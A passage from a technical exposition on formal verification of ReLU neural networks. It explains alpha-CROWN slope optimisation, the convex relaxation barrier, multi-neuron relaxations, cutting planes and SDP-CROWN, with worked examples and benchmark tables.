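|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with rotating weight, ReLU controller | 9 s | 3 s, 12 pieces | 66 s, 240 pieces |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | no result | 67 s, 225 pieces | 825 s, 72 pieces |
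| Robot navigation, standard training | 412 s, repeated splitting | 135 s, 640 pieces | no proof |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 2 s | 22 s, 25 pieces | 8 s |
| Quadrotor | 33 s | 3,466 s, 1,024 pieces | no proof |

On the cart benchmark, JuliaReach's developers found the approximation error "hard to tame" with the ReLU controller. Two other controllers, both with smooth activation functions, needed no splitting and took about 0.1 seconds each. But those tasks covered 5 seconds of motion instead of 20, so the activation function may explain only part of the difference. The quadrotor's controller also has smooth activation functions, so its row does not measure errors at straddling ReLUs.

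On the navigation task, CORA took about 180 times as long for the standard controller as for the one trained to be robust, although both have two hidden layers of 64 ReLU nodes. CORA's developers do not report how much of its performance comes from using polynomial instead of ordinary zonotopes.

Sasaki and colleagues found the 2026 verdicts essentially unchanged from 2025. The main improvement was that JuliaReach ran faster, with its time falling from 232 seconds to 66 on the cart benchmark and from 40 minutes to 14 on the double pendulum. They attribute the speedup to rewritten libraries for the plant analysis, not to tighter bounds for the network.

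immrax's results are hard to compare with the others because it assumes that the controller reacts continuously instead of at fixed time steps. Under that assumption, the single pendulum violates its specification, whereas the other three tools proved the original version safe. For attitude control, the report contradicts itself: its table marks immrax's result as a violation, but the text says immrax verified the property.

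No tool solved the spacecraft docking benchmark in full. Simulated trajectories looked stable, but CORA's reachable set grew uncontrollably over the 40 seconds. JuliaReach could prove the property only after the range of initial velocities was halved. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear safety condition. On the cart-pole benchmark, CORA succeeded only after each initial range was shrunk to 40% of its original width. The controller in that benchmark acts every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, and they suggest that the frequent control steps make the analysis more conservative.

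## Choosing the slopes by optimisation

As example A showed, a rule that sets the lower slope from l and u alone cannot suit every bound. The lower bound on y = h₁ − x is −(1 − α), which is best at α = 1, while h₁ + x needs α = 0. For h₁ − x/2, which equals |x|/2, the best slope lies in between. Its lower bound is the minimum of (α − 1/2)x over [−2, 1]:

| Lower slope α | Lower bound on h₁ − x/2 |
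|---|---|
| 0 (area rule) | −1/2 |
| 1/3 (parallel lines) | −1/6 |
| 1/2 | 0 (exact) |
| 1 | −1 |

Neither fixed rule produces the slope 1/2. But every slope from 0 to 1 is sound, so a program can search that range for the slopes that give the best bound.

### Gradient ascent on the bound

*Fast and Complete* introduced a method for this search, which researchers now call alpha-CROWN. The method finds a lower bound on an output in five steps.

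1. It gives every straddling node a starting slope from a fixed rule such as CROWN's.
2. It back-substitutes to the inputs with these slopes and evaluates the resulting expression over the box. The minimum is the current bound.
3. It computes the derivative of that bound with respect to every slope. Standard machine-learning software can do this, because the bound comes from matrix products and a simple formula for the minimum.
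4. It moves each slope a little in the direction that raises the bound. It then projects the slopes onto [0, 1], which means replacing any slope below 0 by 0 and any slope above 1 by 1.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the bound proves the property, stops improving or reaches a limit on the number of steps.

For an upper bound, step 4 lowers the bound instead. The formula in *Fast and Complete* is misprinted, with the minimum over the slopes for the lower bound and the maximum for the upper bound, which would select the loosest bounds. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) correctly uses the maximum for the lower bound.

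In example A, the derivative of −(1 − α) is always 1, so the slope rises from 0 until the projection stops it at 1, where the bound is exact. For h₁ − x/2, if each step moves the slope by 0.2 times the derivative, the slope takes the values 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and the bound takes the values −0.5, −0.3, −0.1 and −0.2. The last step overshoots and makes the bound worse because the worst input switches from x = 1 to x = −2. Every one of these values is a valid lower bound, so the program can stop at any time and keep the best one, here −0.1. Smaller steps would bring it closer to 0.

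Different bounds can use different slopes at the same node, because each back-substitution is a separate proof. The output's lower and upper bounds can each have their own set of slopes, as can each bound on a hidden node. Storing all these slopes can take a lot of memory. If a layer of 1,000 straddling nodes feeds another layer of 1,000 nodes, the lower bounds on the second layer alone involve a million slopes. Sharing slopes between bounds saves memory but may loosen some of the bounds.

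### The linear program and its dual

If the hidden-layer bounds are fixed, no choice of slopes can give a tighter bound than the linear program that uses the whole triangle at each node. The region between the upper line and a single lower line αp contains the triangle, so the minimum over that region cannot be higher than the minimum over the triangle. *Fast and Complete* notes that the best slopes can match the program's optimum, although gradient ascent may not find them.

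They can match it because of the program's dual. One way to bound a minimum from below is to multiply each constraint by a weight of zero or more and add the results. Any weights give a valid bound, and under *strong duality* the best weights give the minimum itself. At a straddling node, suppose the constraints z ≥ 0 and z ≥ p have weights v and w. Their weighted sum is

(v + w)z ≥ wp, or z ≥ αp with α = w/(v + w).

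The slope is therefore the share of the weight that goes to z ≥ p. For h₁ − x/2, equal weights give h₁ ≥ x/2, which proves that the minimum is 0.

In *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017), Wong and Kolter trained classifiers with guarantees by using a convex region to enclose all the outputs that small input changes can produce. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) shows that Wong and Kolter's dual algorithm is a backward pass with a slope α at each straddling node, and that Fast-Lin and CROWN are special cases of it.

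Salman and colleagues also proved strong duality for these relaxations without assuming, as the usual textbook argument does, that some point satisfies every inequality strictly. Such a point may not exist. For instance, if a pre-activation is always −1 but its stated bounds are −1 and 1, the lower and upper lines together force the output to be 0. Salman and colleagues further proved that the dual of the exact problem gives the same bound as the triangles, even though the exact problem does not relax the ReLU at all.

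### Optimising the hidden-layer bounds as well

A linear program needs fixed bounds l and u for each hidden node, because treating them as variables would make the problem nonlinear. alpha-CROWN computes these bounds by back-substitution, so they depend on the slopes in earlier layers. Optimising those slopes with gradient methods can therefore tighten l and u as well as the output bound.

Suppose y from example A enters a second ReLU, r = ReLU(y), and the network returns r − y. The output is always 0 because y is never negative, but under the area rule the computed range of y crosses zero, so the analysis wrongly treats the second node as straddling.

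| Method | Bounds on y | Upper bound on r − y |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed slopes from the area rule | [−1, 2] | 1 |
| Slopes optimised for the output only, or the linear program | [−1, 2] | 2/3 |
| Slopes optimised for the bounds on y too | [0, 2] | 0 |

The linear program's constraints imply that y is at least 0. But the upper line for r runs from l = −1 to u = 2, so it allows r = 2/3 when y = 0. Optimising the slope for y's lower bound raises l to 0, which makes the second node stable, so it needs no relaxation.

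*Fast and Complete* shows the same effect in a plot of the bound over 200 steps. The linear program's bound was much tighter than the fixed-slope bound at the start, but the optimised bound soon became tighter still. A new linear program that used the optimised hidden-layer bounds gave a bound slightly tighter than the optimised one. So alpha-CROWN can beat a linear program with loose hidden-layer bounds, but not one that also solves linear programs to bound every hidden node.

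### Speed in 2020 and later extensions

*Fast and Complete* tested the method in a verifier that splits straddling nodes into active and inactive cases when a bound is inconclusive. The three networks classify small colour photographs and have between 3,172 and 6,244 ReLUs. The limit was one hour per property, and the table gives mean times in seconds:

| Test set | Linear programs | Fixed slopes on a GPU | Optimised slopes on a GPU |
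|---|---|---|---|
| Base network, easy | 522 | 587 | 12 |
| Base network, medium | 1,335 | 1,470 | 42 |
| Base network, hard | 2,875 | 3,014 | 634 |
| Wide network | 3,326 | 3,457 | 375 |
| Deep network | 2,855 | 2,999 | 82 |

The two GPU columns differ only in whether the program optimised the slopes. Optimising them made it 5 to 50 times faster. The true speedup may be larger on the harder sets, where the fixed-slope times are close to the one-hour limit. With fixed slopes, the GPU was slightly slower than the linear programs, because the looser bounds cancelled out the advantage of faster hardware. The program took 100 gradient steps for the first bound and at most 10 for each later case. Computing a bound this way can be ten to a hundred times faster than solving a linear program. Another GPU method from the same year, which optimises a different dual problem, was about as fast on the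 hard set (628 seconds) but slower on the deep network (230 seconds).

Later work extended slope optimisation beyond ReLU. Many recent networks use smooth activation functions such as GELU, for which it is harder to find a family of lines that are all sound. Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, allow any slope m and shift the line until it is sound. For an activation function f, the offset of an upper line is the largest value of f(p) − mp over inputs p between l and u, and the offset of a lower line is the smallest. Every slope then gives a sound bound, so gradient steps need no separate soundness check.

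A formula gives the exact offset for some activation functions, while for others the program encloses the function between piecewise linear curves and computes the offsets from those. Kern and colleagues needed 154 lines of code for a set of functions that takes 1,340 lines in alpha-CROWN, and they verified up to 7.8 times as many properties as earlier methods. The method adds no new lower lines for ReLU networks, because for slopes α from 0 to 1 the lower offset is 0 and the line is again αp.

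### Example B: an error that no slope can remove

In example B, the two pre-activations are a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂, so s = ReLU(a) + ReLU(b). If both nodes are active, s = 2x₁. If only one is active, s equals a or b. None of these exceeds 2, so the true maximum is 2.

The bounds of −2 and 2 on both hidden-layer pre-activations are exact, so they cannot be tightened. The star's upper bound, s ≤ x₁ + 2, allows s = 3. It depends only on the two upper lines, so alpha-CROWN cannot tighten it by optimising the lower slopes.

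Linear programming does not help either, because the star's bound already uses the whole triangle at each node. The triangle is the smallest convex region containing the ReLU's graph, so any convex relaxation that relates each ReLU only to its own pre-activation allows s = 3. Researchers usually call this kind of relaxation "single-neuron".

Chiu and colleagues trace such errors to the box formed by the pre-activation bounds. They show that, over this box, the best slopes give the exact minimum of any weighted sum of one layer's ReLU outputs. This is a modest result for a single layer, since a slope of 0 already gives that minimum. Optimising the slopes matters because back-substitution continues into earlier layers, but it does not remove the error from the box.

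In example B, the box is the square where a and b each range over [−2, 2], but the reachable pairs satisfy |a| + |b| ≤ 2 and fill only half of it. A linear upper bound that holds on the whole square must be at least 4 at (2, 2) and at least 2 at (2, −2), so it is at least 3 at their midpoint, (2, 0). The network can reach (2, 0), but its output there is 2.

The box can be much less accurate when input changes are limited by Euclidean distance. The corners of the smallest box around an n-dimensional ball are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. By using more accurate sets in this setting, Chiu and colleagues raised the verified accuracy of five image classifiers by 17% to 57.5% compared with earlier methods.

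### The convex barrier study

Salman and colleagues measured how much precision the triangle relaxation loses on trained networks. They solved two linear programs for every hidden node, one for each bound, and then the programs for the output. This gives the tightest bound any single-neuron relaxation can reach, including alpha-CROWN, which came a year later. They compared this bound with the one from Wong and Kolter's fixed-slope dual.

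A network of 10,000 nodes and ten images would require an estimated 100,000 or so linear programs, which would take 11 days on one machine at ten seconds each. The whole study involved roughly 100 million jobs on a cluster of 1,000 machines and used more than 22 years of processor time.

Their first experiment measured robust error, the share of MNIST test images that the network misclassifies after some allowed change to the pixels. An exact solver with a limit of one hour gave the true value or a range for it. The other methods give an upper limit, because they count every image without a proof as an error. These results are for a network with two hidden layers of 100 nodes, with pixel values from 0 to 1:

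| Training method | Allowed change per pixel | True robust error | Upper limit from linear programs throughout | Upper limit from the dual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.2% to 13.5% | 26.4% | 35.1% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.05 | 6.1% to 11.4% | 23.3% | 33.1% |
| With the dual bound | 0.1 | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

For the network with ordinary training, at least 12.9% of the test images are robust, but no single-neuron relaxation can prove that they are. Solving all the linear programs still removed between 35% and 40% of the dual's excess error on that network, but left a large gap. The gap is much smaller for the network trained with the dual bound, so its size depends heavily on training.

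In the second experiment, they searched for the largest change per pixel that each method could certify, using ten images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They also ran an attack that follows the network's gradient to find changes that alter the answer. The average results for three MNIST networks with ordinary training were:

| Network | Dual | Linear program for the output only | Linear programs throughout | Attack |
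|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 100 nodes | 0.0142 | 0.0151 | 0.0158 | 0.0281 |
| Small convolutional network | 0.0150 | 0.0163 | 0.0189 | 0.0527 |
| 9 layers of 500 nodes | 0.0126 | 0.0133 | 0.0168 | 0.0458 |

In the nine-layer network, solving the final linear program exactly added only 5% to the certified change, while tightening the hidden-layer bounds added another 27%. This supports alpha-CROWN's approach of optimising those bounds too. The smaller differences are rough, because the search stopped once it was within 5% of the dual's result.

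On the MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the attack's value was 1.5 to 5 times the certified value. On CIFAR-10 it was 1.5 to 2 times. The true limit lies between the two values, so part of this gap may come from the attack missing smaller harmful changes.

Salman and colleagues call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. It applies to methods that relax each ReLU over the interval [l, u] of its own pre-activation, whether they use linear programs, duals or back-substitution. It does not apply to methods that split nodes into cases or place joint constraints on several nodes.

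A method that treats each ReLU separately can also pass the barrier if it relates each ReLU to its individual inputs instead of their weighted sum. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) uses such a relaxation. In example B, x₁ ≤ 1 implies ReLU(x₁ + x₂) ≤ 1 + x₂ and ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂. Adding these gives s ≤ 2, which is the exact maximum.

### Networks that compute a maximum

The barrier study measured the loss on particular networks. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) proves a more general limit. It calls an analysis *precise* for a network if it gives the exact output range on every input box. No finite ReLU network that computes even a function as simple as max(x₁, x₂) has a precise triangle analysis, however many layers or nodes it has, so building the network differently cannot eliminate the loss for this function.

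The usual network for this function is x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). If both inputs lie in [0, 1], the pre-activation ranges over [−1, 1], and the upper line gives

x₂ + (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2.

This allows an output of 1.5, although the largest true output is 1. The exact range is easy to find by evaluating the maximum at the lowest and highest corners of the box, because the maximum never decreases when either input increases.

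The difficulty starts with two inputs. Baader and colleagues show that every convex or monotone piecewise linear function of one input can be written as a ReLU network for which the triangle analysis is precise. For example, the analysis is precise on every interval when |x| is written as 2ReLU(x) − x, whereas no ReLU network for |x| has a precise analysis with plain intervals.

The theorem sets no minimum size for the error. An earlier result, which Baader and colleagues cite, shows that for any continuous function on a bounded region and any tolerance, some ReLU network approximates the function so that even plain intervals give the function's range on every box to within that tolerance. The theorem therefore rules out exact bounds on every box for a network that computes the maximum exactly, but a network that approximates the maximum can still have nearly exact bounds. The theorem applies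 only to relaxations limited by the triangle. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, show that constraints on several neurons together can give exact bounds for a simple maximum network when its inputs lie between 0 and 1.

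## Relaxing several straddling nodes together

In example B, a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂ each have a maximum of 2, but they cannot both reach it at the same input, because a = 2 requires x₁ = x₂ = 1, where b = 0. A single-neuron relaxation still allows a = b = 2. A *multi-neuron relaxation* accounts for such dependencies by constraining the outputs of several nodes together.

### The joint constraint in example B

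Since ReLU(p) = (p + |p|)/2, the output of example B is

s = (a + b)/2 + (|a| + |b|)/2.

The reachable pairs satisfy |a| + |b| ≤ 2, because a + b = 2x₁ and a − b = 2x₂ both stay between −2 and 2. This gives the joint constraint

s ≤ 1 + (a + b)/2.

The right-hand side equals 1 + x₁, so s is at most 2, which is the exact maximum. Adding the two separate upper lines gives s ≤ 2 + (a + b)/2. This bound has the same slopes but a larger constant, so it allows s to reach 3.

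No convex relaxation of these two nodes is tighter than this constraint combined with the four lower lines. The five inequalities describe a region with five corners, at (a, b) = (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2), each with the correct ReLU outputs. The network can reach all five corners, so any convex region that contains every point the network can reach must also contain this region.

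The improvement depends entirely on which pairs (a, b) are reachable. If every pair in the box [−2, 2] × [−2, 2] were reachable, relaxing the nodes jointly would be no tighter than relaxing them separately. Each point of a triangle is a weighted average of points on that node's ReLU graph. When the nodes can vary independently, combining any point of one triangle with any point of the other therefore gives a weighted average of reachable combinations, which no valid convex constraint can exclude. For the sum s, the bound from separate relaxations, 2 + (a + b)/2, is already exact at all four corners of the box.

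A multi-neuron method therefore needs information about how pre-activations vary together. In example B, bounds on a + b and a − b are enough, and the analyst can compute them by back-substitution, like any other bounds.

### Groups of nodes: k-ReLU and PRIMA

The tightest convex relaxation of a whole layer is the smallest convex set that contains the reachable region for each combination of active and inactive nodes. *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (2021) counts 2ⁿ such regions for n nodes, which makes computing this set infeasible for a layer of normal size. The k-ReLU method, published in 2019, limits the work by dividing the layer into groups of k nodes and relaxing each group jointly.

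Even one group is expensive. k-ReLU computes the smallest convex region exactly, in a space with 2k dimensions, one for each pre-activation and one for each output. Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues (2021), in *PRIMA*, say this severely limits the number and size of the groups. Their own method approximates the region instead, at a cost that grows only polynomially. It has four steps:

1. It chooses overlapping groups, typically of three to five nodes. A layer of 100 nodes has 161,700 possible groups of three, so PRIMA first divides the layer into larger sets, then picks groups within each set and limits how much they overlap.
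2. It bounds each group's pre-activations, along with their sums and differences. This takes 3ᵏ − 1 constraints, which is 8 for a pair of nodes and 242 for five.
3. It cuts the resulting region wherever a pre-activation is zero. Every ReLU is linear on each piece, and the program encloses the pieces in a convex region by solving a series of smaller problems.
4. It adds the constraints from all groups to a linear program for the output.

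In example B, the eight constraints of step 2 describe the diamond |a| + |b| ≤ 2 exactly. Müller and colleagues illustrate their method on the same diamond with one corner cut off.

PRIMA can process up to a hundred times as many groups of nodes as earlier methods. On ReLU image classifiers, it proved robustness for up to 14% more images than earlier work. It also analyzed a self-driving network with more than 100,000 nodes within a few minutes.

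### One node over all its inputs

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* also recovers part of the connection between nodes by relating each ReLU to its individual inputs. Its relaxation is the smallest convex region for a ReLU whose inputs vary over a box. It keeps the lower lines but replaces the single upper line with a family of upper bounds.

To construct one of these bounds, start with every input at the end of its range that makes the pre-activation largest. Then move inputs one at a time to the opposite end for as long as the pre-activation stays at or above zero. Let I be the set of inputs moved so far, v the pre-activation at that point, and h an input whose move would make it negative. The bound is

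z ≤ Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − eᵢ) + v(xₕ − eₕ)/(Eₕ − eₕ),

where the sum runs over the inputs in I, wᵢ is the weight of input i, and eᵢ and Eᵢ are the ends of its range that make the pre-activation smallest and largest.

For ReLU(x₁ + x₂) in example B, the pre-activation starts at 2. Moving x₁ from 1 to −1 lowers it to 0, and moving x₂ as well would make it negative. With I = {1} and v = 0, the bound is z ≤ x₁ + 1. Moving x₂ first gives z ≤ x₂ + 1. The usual upper line, z ≤ 1 + (x₁ + x₂)/2, is the average of these two bounds, so together they are at least as tight everywhere. As before, adding such bounds for the two nodes gives the exact maximum of 2.

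A node with d inputs has between d and ⌈d/2⌉ × C(d, ⌈d/2⌉) such bounds, where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k inputs from d. The upper limit is 1,260 for ten inputs and about 5 × 10³⁰ for a hundred. The program doesn't need to list them, because in time proportional to d it can find the bound that a given point violates most. An earlier mixed-integer encoding by Anderson and colleagues describes the same region with one extra variable per node, but it is unclear how to use that variable in back-substitution.

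These bounds are computed as if the node's inputs varied independently over a box. If example B had an intermediate layer of always active nodes computing a + 2 and b + 2, and the final ReLUs subtracted the 2, each final ReLU would have only one input. Its upper bound would then be the usual line, and the computed maximum would return to 3. The joint constraint on both final ReLUs would still give a maximum of 2.

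Two algorithms in the paper use the new bounds. One back-substitutes as DeepPoly does, finds the values at which the computed bound is reached, and replaces any upper line that those values show to be loose. The other adds violated bounds to a linear program in three rounds. The table gives the number of digit images proved robust, out of the first 1,000 test images. It includes kPoly, the k-ReLU tool:

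| Method | 6 × 100 nodes | 9 × 200 nodes | Small convolutional | Large convolutional, robust training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 160 | 259 | 162 | 652 |
| DeepPoly with the new bounds | 279 | 392 | 274 | 691 |
| Linear programs with triangles | 201 | 307 | 242 | 743 |
| Linear programs with the new bounds | 429 | 528 | 436 | 771 |
| kPoly | 441 | 506 | 347 | 736 |
| Images on which an attack failed | 842 | 911 | 746 | 831 |

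On the three networks without robust training, DeepPoly with the new bounds verified more images than linear programs with triangles. It was also much faster, taking 57 seconds per image on the network with nine layers of 200 nodes, compared with 47 minutes for the linear programs. Adding the new bounds to the linear programs slowed them by a factor of 1.2 to 2.7 on most of these networks and about 4 on the robustly trained one. kPoly's reported times, on different hardware, were between 40 seconds and 8 minutes.

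All of these methods leave many images undecided on the networks without robust training. Some of those images may not be robust, because the number of images on which the attack fails is only an upper limit on the number of robust images.

### Cutting planes

A cutting plane, or cut, is an extra linear constraint that removes part of a relaxation without removing any case that still matters. Cuts often use δ, the variable in a ReLU's mixed-integer encoding that is 1 if the node is active and 0 if it is inactive. The relaxed encoding lets δ take any value from 0 to 1 but still requires z ≤ uδ.

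Suppose an analyst wants to prove s ≤ 2.5 in example B. Separate triangles allow s = 3, so they cannot prove it. If both nodes are active, however, s = 2x₁, which is at most 2, so any violation must have at least one inactive node. The analyst can therefore add the cut

δ₁ + δ₂ ≤ 1.

Both nodes have u = 2, so s ≤ 2δ₁ + 2δ₂ ≤ 2 in every remaining case, which proves the property. Both nodes are active at some inputs, such as x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, but the cut can exclude these inputs because the analyst has already shown that they are safe.

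GCP-CROWN (2022) adds cuts to back-substitution by giving each cut a nonnegative weight and optimising the weights together with the lower slopes. It gets its cuts by running a mixed-integer solver, which adds computation. BICCOS (2024) instead derives cuts from cases that a branch-and-bound search has already settled, as in the example, so it can't produce any until splitting has begun.

Chiu and colleagues compared BICCOS with β-CROWN, which splits nodes but does not add these cuts. With a limit of 150 seconds per image, the cuts raised verified accuracy by one percentage point on each of five image classifiers without special regularisation. These tests restrict input changes by Euclidean distance, for which interval-based bounds are very loose, so they are a poor guide to how much cuts help when the inputs vary over a box. Chiu and colleagues left out GCP-CROWN because its procedure does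 not generate suitable cuts for Euclidean distance.

### Joint bounds for a few chosen nodes

Most nodes may not need a joint constraint. Shmuel and Katz generate constraints for only two or three straddling nodes in one layer. They score each node by its estimated contribution to the width of the output bound, choose the layer with the highest total score, and take its highest-scoring nodes.

Each constraint limits a sum or difference of the chosen nodes' distances from their upper or lower lines. To find the limit, the program bounds this sum or difference separately for each combination of active and inactive nodes, then keeps the loosest bound. In example B, one such sum is s − (a + b)/2. It equals x₁ if both nodes are active, x₂ or −x₂ if only one is, and −x₁ if neither is. All four values are at most 1, which again gives the joint constraint s ≤ 1 + (a + b)/2.

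Two nodes have four such combinations of signs, three nodes have 20, and four have 72, so Shmuel and Katz stop at three. They ran the method once, before any splitting, in the verifier Marabou, which used DeepPoly for all later bounds. With a limit of just under four hours per query, the results on 344 robustness queries for digit classifiers were:

| Initial bounds | Queries solved |
|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 202 |
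| Joint bounds for two or three chosen nodes | 301 |
| Joint bounds for nearly all straddling nodes | 94 |

The joint bounds for nearly all nodes were probably tighter, but they usually took too long to compute. Most of the gain from choosing a few nodes came from one network with eight layers of 100 nodes, where the number of queries solved rose from 33 to 98. On many easier queries, the extra work made Marabou slower. The eight-layer network uses leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative inputs by a small slope, and none of the other networks uses only ReLUs either, so the size of the gain may not carry over to ordinary ReLU networks.

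### Geometric and functional loss

Chiu and colleagues divide the error of a relaxed layer into two parts. *Geometric loss* comes from replacing the reachable pre-activations with a larger set. *Functional loss* comes from using a linear bound on the ReLU outputs that is looser than necessary over that set. A smaller set therefore helps only if the linear bound is fitted to it.

The error in example B comes from using the square instead of the diamond. With the diamond, the analysis can keep the slopes of the separate upper lines and reduce the constant from 2 to 1.

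For a different reachable set, the same slopes would overestimate the maximum. Suppose the reachable pairs filled the triangle with corners (−2, 2), (2, 0) and (0, −2). Both nodes would still range over [−2, 2], and the separate lines would again give s ≤ 2 + (a + b)/2. At (−2, 2) the network's output and the bound are both 2, so the constant cannot decrease while the slopes stay fixed. At (2, 0) the bound is still 3. Since s is convex and equals 2, 2 and 0 at the three corners, s ≤ 2 throughout the triangle. Even with the exact reachable set, the analysis must change the slopes to reach the exact maximum.

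On a box, alpha-CROWN has no functional loss, so its error within a layer is geometric. That error can become very large if the inputs vary over a Euclidean ball.

### SDP-CROWN: inputs in a Euclidean ball

Enclosing a ball in a box loses precision because the box lets every coordinate reach its limit at the same time. Semidefinite programs, which optimise over matrices with no negative eigenvalues, can represent how the coordinates limit one another. They give tight bounds, but their running time grows with roughly the cube of the number of nodes, which makes them impractical beyond about 10,000 nodes. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives from such a program a linear bound that can be used in back-substitution and adds one parameter per layer, instead of n² for a layer of n nodes.

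Let the pre-activations p lie in a ball with centre q and radius ρ. For any output weights c, slopes g and parameter λ > 0, the bound is

Σ cᵢReLU(pᵢ) ≥ Σ gᵢpᵢ − ½[λ(ρ² − Σ qᵢ²) + (Σ φᵢ²)/λ],

where φᵢ is the smallest of cᵢ − gᵢ − λqᵢ, gᵢ + λqᵢ and 0.

The bound can also be proved directly. Inside the ball, Σ(pᵢ − qᵢ)² − ρ² is never positive, so adding λ/2 times this quantity to Σ cᵢReLU(pᵢ) − Σ gᵢpᵢ gives a value no larger than the original expression. The result is a constant plus a separate term for each node. Each term has minimum −φᵢ²/(2λ), found by treating positive and negative pᵢ separately. Adding these minima to the constant gives the bound.

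For an upper bound on the sum of n ReLUs over a ball centred at zero, set every cᵢ to −1 and every gᵢ to −1/2. The best λ is √n/(2ρ), and reversing the signs gives

Σ ReLU(pᵢ) ≤ ½ Σ pᵢ + ρ√n/2.

Bounding each ReLU with its own upper line gives the same slopes but a constant of nρ/2, which is √n times as large. With 100 nodes and ρ = 1, ½ Σ pᵢ is at most 5 on the ball, so the computed maximum is 10 with the new bound and 55 with separate lines. The true maximum is also 10, which occurs when every pre-activation is 0.1.

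Chiu and colleagues tested SDP-CROWN on a network of about 65,000 nodes that classifies small colour photographs. It verified 63.5% of the test images, taking an average of 73 seconds each. The interval-based tools alpha-CROWN and BICCOS verified 2.5% and 6.0%. A very simple method, which multiplies together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a change in its input, verified 47.5%. The interval-based tools did worse than this because they lose so much precision by enclosing a ball in a box.

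### The affine-image version

Training had kept that network's stretching factors small. SDP-CROWN is less effective on networks without this restriction, because it encloses each layer's pre-activations in an ellipsoid whose axes are parallel to the coordinate axes. Multiplying by a weight matrix usually tilts the ellipsoid, so the method has to enclose the tilted ellipsoid in another axis-aligned one.

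Suppose two nodes compute a = x₁ + 0.1x₂ and b = x₁ − 0.1x₂, with the inputs in a disc of radius 1. The reachable pairs (a, b) form a narrow, tilted ellipse, and a and b never differ by more than 0.2. SDP-CROWN encloses the ellipse in a disc of radius √2, which allows them to differ by as much as 2. Adding the nodes' separate ranges as constraints does not reduce this difference, because the point (1, −1) lies within both ranges and the disc.

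The version that Chiu and colleagues published in 2026 reduces geometric loss by keeping the tilted set itself, described as the affine image of the previous layer's ellipsoid under the layer's weights and constants. If the inputs form an ellipsoid, the first layer's pre-activation set is then exact. Later layers still carry errors from earlier ones, but the weight matrix adds none. The method also reduces functional loss by optimising the slopes g freely instead of taking them from alpha-CROWN.

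Keeping the tilted set would normally require satisfying a condition on a large, dense matrix at every optimisation step. The new method instead requires a parameter σ to be at least as large as each row's diagonal entry plus the absolute values of its other entries. This condition is simpler but stricter, so meeting it for every row guarantees the original one. Adjustable scaling factors make it less strict. The method suits convolutional layers, where two inputs interact only if they appear in the same small window, so most of the matrix is zero.

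The table gives verified accuracy on the five networks without special regularisation. The last column gives the share of images on which an attack failed to change the network's answer, which is an upper limit on the share any method could verify.

| Network | alpha-CROWN | BICCOS | SDP-CROWN | Affine-image version | Same, with splitting | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ordinary training | 3% | 30.5% | 42% | 69% | 86.5% | 98% |
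| Digits, adversarial training | 0% | 3.5% | 33% | 90.5% | 96.5% | 98.5% |
| Photographs, ordinary training | 5% | 25% | 34.5% | 51.5% | 61.5% | 75.5% |
| Photographs, adversarial training (A-Adv) | 0.5% | 13.5% | 9% | 39.5% | 49% | 63.5% |
| Photographs, adversarial training (A-Adv4) | 0.5% | 13.5% | 14.5% | 37.5% | 42% | 53% |

Even without splitting, the new method beat the best earlier result on every network. It averaged 4 to 25 seconds per image, compared with 7 to 8 for SDP-CROWN. On nine networks trained to have small stretching factors, where axis-aligned ellipsoids already work well, the gain over SDP-CROWN was only 2 to 11.5 points.

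On the five networks, the program applied the affine-image constraint only to the first layer, so most of the geometric loss from deeper layers may remain.

### Why joint constraints cannot always be exact

With enough computation, joint constraints give exact bounds for any network with one hidden layer. Mao and colleagues prove that this fails for deeper networks. Even if the analysis computes the smallest convex region for each whole layer, the error in the bounds can be arbitrarily large for some networks.

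Their counterexample has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each in [−1, 1], and computes

u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5), u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5),

y = |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|.

A second hidden layer computes each absolute value as the sum of two ReLUs, for example |u₁ − 1| = ReLU(u₁ − 1) + ReLU(1 − u₁).

If both nodes in the first layer are active, then u₁ + u₂ = −2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1, so y = 2 − u₁ − u₂ is at least 1. If either node is inactive, its output is 0 and its absolute-value term alone contributes 1 to y. The true minimum is therefore 1, which the network reaches at u₁ = 1, u₂ = 0, among other points.

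The input (−1, −1) gives (u₁, u₂) = (2, 0), and (−1, 1) gives (0, 2). Every convex set that contains both points also contains their midpoint, (1, 1), where y would be 0. No input produces this midpoint, since u₁ and u₂ cannot both be positive and add up to 2.

The constraints on the second layer cannot exclude (1, 1) either. A layer-by-layer analysis builds them to hold for every point in the set it received from the first layer, and that set contains (1, 1). The analysis's lower bound on y is therefore at most 0. Multiplying the output by 1,000 increases the error from 1 to 1,000.

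Constraints that span several layers would solve this example, since a region that covers the whole network at once is exact. Mao and colleagues show that constraints limited to any fixed share of the layers below 100% can still fail. Suppose each constraint may span up to 90% of the layers. If we insert enough layers between the two halves of the counterexample, each copying its input, the network's output stays the same but no constraint reaches from one half to the other. Mao and colleagues have checked their proofs in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics.

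### Rewriting the network or dividing its inputs

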